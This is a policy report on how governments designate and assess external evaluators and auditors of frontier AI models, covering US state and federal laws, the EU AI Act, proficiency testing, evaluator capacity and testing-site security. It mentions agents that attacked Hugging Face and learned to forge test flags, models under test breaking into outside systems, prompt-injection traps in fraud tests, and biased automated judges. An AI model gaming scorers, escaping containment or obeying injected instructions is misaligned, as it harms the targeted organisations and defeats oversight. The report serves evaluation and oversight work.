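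An auditor registers by filing its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations or certifications it holds, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must refer to the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The agency publishes all this with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require the agency to judge whether the methods work before issuing a registration number, so an accredited laboratory and a newcomer with no record can both get one.

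The law regulates auditors mainly through duties that apply once they are on the register. The people assigned to an audit must collectively have the knowledge and skills to do it competently. The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, keep its evidence for at least ten years, and describe in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. If this reporting duty applied to frontier testing, SecureBio would have to mention its shortened testing time wherever the lack of time limited the findings.

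Auditors may not evaluate their own work. Goodfire, for example, could not audit monitoring tools that it had helped OpenAI to build. Auditors also may not take or negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred such jobs for 12 months after the audit and would have started registration in 2027. The enacted text lets auditors apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. A registered firm may not assign someone to audit work for which that person had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet these independence rules by following those of their own profession.

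Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and it may remove an auditor from the register for a violation after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

A capture-the-flag test of a new model is probably not a covered audit, because it measures the model rather than the company's controls. A check of whether a developer follows its own safety rules probably is, because it would assess controls that state law requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Of California's two laws, the compulsory one thus involves almost no assessment of competence at the point of entry, unlike the voluntary one, which involves a real assessment.

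### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws on which the act builds. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and the audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

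A large frontier developer must hire a qualified, independent third party every year to audit its compliance with its own published safety framework. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and must send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

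The auditor's task is to compare the developer's conduct with its promises, although Morrison Foerster describes these as safety audits of frontier models. If a developer promises in its framework to test for hacking ability before every release, the auditor has to find out whether the developer ran those tests, but need not run any itself. A developer with a vague framework will also find it easier to pass than one with precise commitments. Nobody has a contract to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules (see Section 1). From 2028, the Illinois audit should fill that gap for the developers it covers.

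The developer picks the auditor, which leaves open what "qualified" means. An accounting firm might be good at tracing decisions through company records but unable to judge the quality of a capability test, while METR might have the opposite strengths. California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, and a developer could point to a California designation as evidence that its auditor is qualified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act reserves the regulation of AI to the state, so Illinois cities cannot settle the question with their own rules.

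### The federal cyber review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order is in force and directs federal agencies, but it places no duty on developers. The Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this designation after consulting other officials. The designation applies to models, not to the organisations that test them.

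A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, who are early users such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the order, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

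Government agencies do the testing. The order does not name a testing site, but some of the work presumably takes place in classified facilities, since the benchmark is classified. The order gives private evaluators no role, although agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". METR or Irregular could still test the same model under a separate agreement with its developer, without knowing which tests the government had run.

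The order's 30 days are about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that wants to help could offer just three days.

The White House told reporters it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported in August that officials were still settling the roles of CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI. CAISI, the government's main civilian evaluator of frontier models, therefore had no settled public role in the review. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, even those with strong cyber capabilities. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal.

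The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's role is too broad because the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no qualified outsider to catch its errors. The article proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Such centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. The assessors would do the technical work and cleared agencies would make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services for federal use.

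This is a practical way to bring in outside expertise. The centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers for money. They are less independent of the government than of developers. Several work for the department that contains the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from that department. The proposal also offers little to METR, Apollo Research and the other private evaluators with the most experience of frontier models.

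### Bills in Congress

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give private evaluators a federally licensed role. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Every large frontier developer would hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework, roughly as in Illinois. The auditor would not need a licence, but would have to demonstrate competence, including experience of working with specialists in frontier model safety. The very largest developers would also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the measures taken under it are adequate. A developer that fully complied with a weak framework could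 still fail this second review, which addresses the weakness of the Illinois audit.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An earlier draft from June gave this job to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An advantage of the change is that CAISI, which tests models itself, would not license organisations that do similar work.

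The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an applicant for a licence to submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry as a whole, which is stricter than California's requirement of independence from the company under assessment. The Under Secretary must also find that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined in the bill as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

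No evaluator can honestly promise that, because it can find faults and recommend repairs, but only the developer can make the repairs. The bill's revocation rules partly account for this. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified fall short, unless it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. It also loses its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete, a risk that ordinary accreditation handles with periodic checks. These rules would discourage lenient assessments, but they might also discourage applicants, who are already scarce.

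The bill makes some allowance for the shortage. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so a developer could not be in breach merely because no licensed IVO existed. An IVO could also subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for the result. A large firm could hold the licence and hire a small laboratory such as SecureBio for the biology work, although the subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

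The bill does not set a standard for testing sites either. It assumes that much of the work will take place on the developer's premises. In the annual audit, a developer could insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. For the licensed assessment, the developer must give timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the developer's security rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The IVO would report at least every six months and disclose any material limits on its access.

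The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to third-party auditing, and names SB 315 as one of the laws the bill targets. SB 813 might survive because it places no duty on developers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry.

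OpenAI supports the bill's third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a House vote in December. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control the House and the committee that holds this bill, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. The sponsors may therefore have to start again under a new chair.

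A 2025 bill would have kept testing inside the government. It would have given the Department of Energy 90 days to start standardised and sometimes classified evaluations of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### External evaluators under the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, but it lets them do the work internally. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Signatories commit to also having "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test their models, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe enough.

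Under the Code, an adequately qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk it is evaluating, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have appropriate information security, internally and in its dealings with others, and agree to respect commercial confidentiality if it needs sensitive information. The Code separately defines an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control its conclusions. SB 813 defines independence in very similar terms, but it leaves out financial dependence and regulates payment instead.

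The Code therefore requires a security check before an evaluation starts, whereas California mentions security only as a reason for suspension. But the Code does not define "appropriate" or set specific requirements for the evaluator's premises or computing power. An evaluator that works through the developer's remote interface could reasonably have lighter security than one that holds a copy of the weights.

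The developer decides whether an evaluator qualifies and explains its choice in the model report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can challenge a poor choice but does not keep a list of approved evaluators under the Code, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same laboratory. A public list would spare evaluators from having to prove their qualifications to each developer, and would make it harder for a developer to reject a demanding evaluator as unqualified.

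If a signatory searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception is sensible when few organisations can test for a particular risk, but it also weakens the commitment to outside evaluation for those risks.

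### The Commission's experts and testing structures

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or because the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance. No US authority has this power under the laws described here. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation. The developer must provide access to the model, and if it does not, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

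The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. They must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. An evaluator with a current contract from OpenAI would have trouble meeting the independence condition, even for an evaluation of a Google model. The condition prevents conflicts of interest but shrinks the pool of evaluators, because the people who know frontier models best often learned about them by working with developers.

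The Commission's power to appoint experts under Article 92 is the closest either jurisdiction comes to designating outsiders for compulsory frontier testing. The Commission appoints them for an evaluation and does not grant a laboratory lasting approval. Article 92 does not specify where testing takes place. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it sets the details in separate implementing rules.

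Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" to provide standing capacity, but sets no deadline. The structure would test products for public authorities, develop new methods of analysis, and give independent technical advice to the Commission, national regulators and the board of member state representatives. It would serve regulators, so a developer could not use it to obtain a certificate before releasing a model.

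Article 84 draws on the EU's 2019 regulation on checking products already on the market. That regulation lets the Commission designate a public laboratory or one of its own as a Union testing facility, and requires the facility to be accredited. Article 84 borrows only the regulation's list of tasks and does not mention accreditation, so the Commission may be free to designate a structure that no accreditor has examined. If the accreditation requirement did apply, Article 84 could produce the first public laboratory accredited to test frontier models.

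### Notified bodies

The best-developed designation system in the AI Act does not cover frontier models as such. Under this system, member states designate organisations to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, and notify the Commission of each one. These organisations are called notified bodies. High-risk systems are those with uses the Act singles out, such as identifying people from their faces or acting as a safety component in a medical device. For many other high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants, the supplier does the check itself.

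To qualify, a body must show that it is competent and independent of the companies it assesses, and that it has enough staff, sound procedures and liability insurance. It must also meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements". The body can support its application with a certificate from the national accreditor, which is the clearest link in EU AI law between accreditation and designation. If it has no certificate, it can submit other evidence.

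If a company built a tool on top of a frontier model to find tumours in scans, a notified body would assess whether the tool is accurate and safe for that purpose. If other methods failed to settle the matter, the body could request access to the trained model and its parameters. It would not assess whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that is irrelevant to the tool's approval. The developer of the underlying model can release it in the EU without consulting a notified body.

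### The schemes compared

| Scheme and status | Who designates or chooses | What is checked | Is use compulsory? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Risk assessment methods, staff expertise, conflicts of interest, independence | No | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody designates; auditors register with the agency | Filing of required information; conduct after registration | Yes, for anyone offering or conducting covered audits | Register opens by 1 January 2029 |
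| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developer chooses the auditor | Auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer | Yes, for large frontier developers | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | No private evaluators; NSA director designates models | Cyber capabilities of the model | No | 2 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs | Independence from the AI industry, methods, staff, plan for corrective action | Yes, for the very largest developers | None unless Congress passes it |
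| EU Code of Practice (voluntary code) | Developer chooses the evaluator | Expertise, information security, confidentiality, independence | Only as a commitment by signatories, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 92 (law) | Commission appoints experts | AI expertise, independence from all providers, ability to work objectively | Yes, if the AI Office opens an evaluation | 2 August 2026 |
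| AI Act, Article 84 (law) | Commission designates testing support structures | No criteria in the article | Not a service for developers | 2 August 2026; no deadline for designation |
| AI Act, notified bodies (law) | Member states | Competence, independence, resources, procedures, cybersecurity | Yes, for some high-risk systems; no, for frontier models as such | Rules on the bodies since 2 August 2025; duties on high-risk systems come later |

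## Tests of competence and capacity

California's agency will have to decide whether each applicant has enough technical expertise, and developers that sign the EU's Code already decide whether their evaluators are qualified. No US or EU rule in force specifies how to measure expertise or how much work an evaluator should be able to take on. Accreditors in older industries have ways of measuring both, and voluntary standards for reporting AI evaluations suggest a few more. For frontier testing, these measures are still proposals or practices borrowed from other fields.

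### What an assessor would measure

An assessor would begin by comparing the staff's skills with the tests in the declared scope. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that writing even a simple set of questions can require extensive knowledge of virology. A team that runs good hacking tests may have nobody who can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Some tests also require security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how many. For example, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot a biology experiment need not contain secrets. At an evaluator with a dozen staff, the assessor should also ask what happens when someone leaves, since one resignation could leave it unable to run a particular test.

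An evaluator needs computing power for its own tools and targets, and enough access to the model under test. Access often runs out first. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage caps, so they cannot finish large evaluations before release. The assessor should also check who can withdraw the evaluator's computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between resources that an evaluator controls for a funded period and credits that a provider may withdraw. An evaluator that depends on credits could evaluate one model well and be unable to repeat the evaluation on the next.

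The developer mostly decides how much time an evaluator gets with the model, so the assessor would check what the evaluator does when time is short. A competent evaluator would drop some tests and say so in its report instead of running all of them badly.

Test material is expensive when it has to be new to the model. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy details of those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a test.

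How a test is marked matters as much as the tasks in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, includes an example of how to report agreement between human markers. Under the standard, evaluators who use a model as a marker should name it and describe any modifications. One reason is that automated markers can recognise models from their own family and give them higher scores.

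Finally, someone else should be able to repeat the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed for reproduction. For six models, different organisations had published scores too far apart to treat as comparable. A missing detail can make it impossible to find out why two scores differ, though it does not make either score wrong. MMLU-Pro is simple to run, whereas a hacking test has more settings to record, including the tools, the number of attempts and the state of the target computers.

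### A proficiency test, step by step

Two careful laboratories with complete records may still get different results. Older industries use proficiency tests to find such differences. For example, an organiser checks water laboratories by dividing a large sample into bottles, sending one to each laboratory and comparing the lead content they report. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. No accreditor appears to have organised a proficiency test for frontier evaluators, but a hypothetical one could work as follows.

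The organiser chooses a model and makes sure every laboratory gets the same version. A model with published weights is the easiest choice, because the organiser can check that all the copies are identical. The organiser writes 40 new hacking tasks and solves each one to confirm that a solution exists. It also sets which tools the model gets and how much text it may produce, and allows ten attempts at each task.

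Seven laboratories then run the tasks by the same deadline, without discussing them. Each sends back its score, its estimate of the uncertainty and the full transcripts. Hard tasks would lower every score alike, so they cannot explain differences between laboratories, but randomness in the model's answers can explain small differences. If the model succeeds in 30% of the 400 attempts, the standard error from this randomness is at most about 2.3 percentage points.

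Suppose the laboratories report 21, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33 and 45%. The organiser takes the middle score, 31%, as its reference value. It has decided in advance to accept a standard deviation of 4 points, which allows for randomness and small differences in equipment. Each laboratory then receives a z-score:

z = (laboratory's score − reference value) / accepted standard deviation

A z-score from −2 to 2 is conventionally satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure, and anything in between gets a warning. Five of the laboratories pass. The one that reported 21% has a z-score of −2.5 and gets a warning, while the one that reported 45% has a z-score of 3.5 and fails. The organiser would read their transcripts to find out what went wrong. The laboratory with the low result may have had a faulty network, and the one with the high result may have left an answer where the model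 could find it.

A test with fixed settings measures whether a laboratory can run an evaluation correctly, but not whether it can bring out a model's full ability. To test that, the organiser would need another round in which each laboratory uses its own prompts and scaffolding. In that round, the organiser should compare each laboratory's score with the highest score the organiser can confirm, rather than with the median. The median is a good reference when laboratories measure the lead in a water sample, because most of them should come close to the true value. But if one evaluator gets a model to solve 45% of the tasks without cheating, the model has that ability, and the evaluators that reported 31% underestimated it.

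A score on a capture-the-flag test needs careful checking, because a model can submit the right flag without breaking into anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked out how their test generated its flags before they attacked Hugging Face. They could have produced the right flag without solving the task, and METR's understanding is that the scorer would have accepted it.

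A proficiency test is harder to organise for work that does not produce a score. For reviews of written safety arguments, the organiser could plant known errors in a document and count how many each evaluator finds. The organiser could also train a model to hide a particular behaviour and see which evaluators discover it.

A bigger obstacle is that only a few organisations can test for some risks. The median score of four laboratories is unreliable if three make the same mistake. The organiser would also need fresh tasks for each round, since participants would know the old ones and newer models might have trained on them.

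### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have come closest to a proficiency test in the joint exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute says the network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The exercises are voluntary, and their results have no legal consequences. Adan and colleagues found three published exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since.

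The US, UK and Singapore institutes carried out the first joint exercise as a pilot. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform, and other institutes judged the answers in languages their staff knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has a separate chapter on each of nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. Judges who knew Kiswahili noticed that models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

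The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average, and the smaller one in 23%.

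Two other models also judged the agents' behaviour, and their verdicts differed from those of human judges in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. The models were usually more lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator that relies on automated judges should therefore have people check a sample in every language it reports on. The human judges also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor.

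The UK led the strand on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two open models on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one with 40 tasks and one with 79. They used the same baseline settings, with ten attempts per task, and then each varied different settings to see what changed the scores. Several of the findings would help an assessor decide what to require:

- On the set of 79 tasks, one model solved 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 49%. A single attempt at each task would therefore have been a poor guide.
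- Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Extra attempts average out a model's randomness, but they do not make up for having few tasks.
- Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. A stronger model might have made better use of the extra room.
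- On the same 79 tasks, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions named a file that did not exist, and this caused four failures in ten attempts.

An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have underestimated both models, although the faults did not necessarily cause every failure in which they appeared, and a better model could have worked around many of them. The report also contains an error of the kind an assessor should look for. In its statistical analysis, higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened Model E's performance but not Model F's. The closing recommendations swap the two models.

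Three laboratories had the same models, tasks and settings, which is most of what a proficiency test needs. But the institutes wanted to improve their methods, and the published analysis compares models and settings instead of grading the institutes. In the fraud strand, Singapore ran the main tests, so there was little to compare between institutes. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, though both contributed language work and analysis, and Kenya wrote new fraud tasks. The records do not show whether either institute could have run the tests itself. Taking part in a joint exercise is therefore weak evidence that an institute can run an evaluation on its own.

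The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since concentrated on shared guidance. NIST (2026) reported that members and industry representatives reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The network's best-practice document, published in July 2026, treats tracking results and debugging the evaluation as separate steps. This separation is a sensible response to the faults in the third exercise, and the next step would be to publish each institute's baseline scores side by side.

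### How much evaluators can do now

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The president has requested $27 million for 2027. The institute estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan.

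Other estimates are similar or higher. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that $15 million is too little to assess models systematically, and asks for at least $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. All three organisations want CAISI to grow, so their estimates are more useful as a guide to what such work costs than as neutral advice on what to spend.

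The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year. It adds 10% for other overheads, and then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people, $27 million for about 59 and $84 million for about 185. Private evaluators also work in small teams. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI, and three people investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR.

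That investigation shows how much computing a small team can use. METR estimates that it spent roughly $400,000 on API credits, which pay for use of a model over the developer's remote interface. AI agents did much of the analysis and had to work through about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. If CAISI's computing costs equaled 8% of its staff and overhead costs, as the Institute for Progress assumes, about $1 million of its $15 million would go to computing, enough for two and a half investigations of that size.

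OpenAI gave METR free credits and unusually high usage limits. METR took no payment, but the scale of its investigation depended on the company it was investigating. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a notice on the California State Senate's website. Since automated graders can favour models from their own family, an assessor should ask how METR checked the model's judgements against human ones.

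Some testers told Axios that they used to have weeks to study a model before release and now have days. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed short testing windows and limited access to companies taking part voluntarily, which he said means "you have to stay on their good side".

### A queue with one team

Budgets and staff numbers do not show how soon an evaluator can start a new test. Consider an invented evaluator with one team, which tests one model at a time in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and the length of a test varies widely around an average of three weeks. If u is the share of the team's time in use, the average wait before a test begins is:

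average wait = u / (1 − u) × average test length

When the team is busy 60% of the time, the wait is 0.6 / 0.4 × 3, or 4.5 weeks. At 90%, it is 0.9 / 0.1 × 3, or 27 weeks. A team that never paused could complete about 17 tests a year, so roughly 10 requests a year would keep it busy 60% of the time and roughly 16 would keep it busy 90% of the time. About five more requests a year therefore make the wait six times as long.

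The wait grows this quickly because the team cannot use its idle weeks to work on requests that arrive later. When two requests arrive together or a test overruns, a team with spare time soon catches up, but a team that is nearly always busy starts every later test in the queue late as well. If every test took exactly three weeks, the waits would be half as long, at 2.25 and 13.5 weeks. If developers released their models in bursts, the waits would be longer.

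A frontier developer would probably release a model without waiting 27 weeks for a voluntary test, or ask for a shorter test. If the team in the example cut its average test from three weeks to two and accepted the same 16 requests, it would be busy 60% of the time instead of 90%, and the wait would fall from 27 weeks to 3. Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to shorten tests. An overloaded evaluator may run tests that are too short and have no visible queue, which is consistent with what testers told Axios.

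An assessor should compare each test's planned length with its actual length, and also ask about waiting times. An accreditor could also expect evaluators to keep some of their time free, although idle teams still have to be paid. Teams that share one queue can keep waits short with less spare time, which is one argument for hub-and-spoke networks.

### The shortage of medical device assessors

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which is in force, required more assessments than the approved bodies, known as notified bodies, could carry out. It made the rules for these bodies stricter and required them to apply for designation again. Manufacturers of devices approved under the old rules had until May 2024 to obtain new certificates.

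By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadline. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Fewer than 40 notified bodies had been designated under the new rules, and the Commission feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided manufacturers applied in time. It also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, in 2022 and 2024.

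Frontier testing has the same weakness, because specialist assessors take years to train and setting a legal deadline does not increase their number. Illinois has set 1 January 2028 as the date for its first audits without knowing how many qualified auditors there will be. However, notified bodies had thousands of devices to assess, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A few additional capable evaluators would therefore help considerably, although several developers might want them in the same month.

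The comparison with medical devices is weakest on the effects of extending a deadline. The devices that stayed on sale had at least passed the older checks, and doctors had experience of using them. A new frontier model may have had no outside test, so postponing a compulsory test until after its release could leave the public with only the developer's own assurances. The proposed FRONTIER Act ties its deadline to the supply of IVOs, but a single licensed IVO with room for one client would start the countdown for every developer that must retain one. It would be safer to start the countdown only when licensed IVOs have enough capacity for all of those developers.

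## Security tests of a testing site

A testing site has to keep intruders from stealing the model. It also has to contain the model, which means keeping it from acting on anything outside the test. Doing one well does not help much with the other. For example, guards and vetted staff make the weights harder to steal, but they will not stop a model from attacking an outside website if someone has left a network connection open.

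No US or EU rule in force defines either duty for a site that tests frontier models, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice specifies only "appropriate" information security. Researchers have published proposals, mostly about theft. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices in the summer of 2026, after models under test broke into other organisations' systems. An accreditor could inspect a site against these proposals and practices, along with ordinary information security standards, but none appears to do so yet.

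### How access creates a risk of theft

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, convened a taskforce on the risks of giving evaluators access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published its main result in May. It is a matrix that matches each kind of access with the risks it creates. A rating is high if the access is the main way to carry out an attack, medium if it helps considerably, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings that matter most for a site:

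| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

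Reading the internals is rated high for theft because the internals include the weights, which a thief can copy directly. Sending prompts is rated medium, even though the evaluator never touches the weights, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. OpenAI did not accuse an evaluator, but evaluators send prompts in very large numbers, so a thief with an evaluator's login might go unnoticed for a while.

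The ratings are expert judgements. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the paper draws on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Hurel and colleagues also used published research and known incidents, but they call the ratings indicative and concede that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google funded the work, which matters because a developer could use high ratings as a reason to refuse access. However, the first recommendation on RUSI's summary page for the paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, which suggests that the paper was not meant to keep evaluators out.

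The paper covers only tests of closed models by private evaluators and independent researchers, leaving out open models and tests by government regulators and law enforcement. Leaving out open models makes sense for theft, because anyone can download them, but less sense for containment, because no developer is watching the test when an evaluator runs an open model on its own machines. Hurel and colleagues also mostly set aside harm that a model causes by misbehaving, and concentrate on what people do with access. An accreditor who inspected a site with the matrix alone would therefore examine the site's duty to prevent theft but not its duty to contain the model.

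Known leaks suggest that an accreditor should pay as much attention to people as to firewalls. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, a model leaked from the French company Mistral. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, cite reports that Mistral had shared it with a few other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. Not all the recipients were evaluators, and Mistral shared its model for product development, but an evaluator who receives a copy of the weights could leak them in much the same way.

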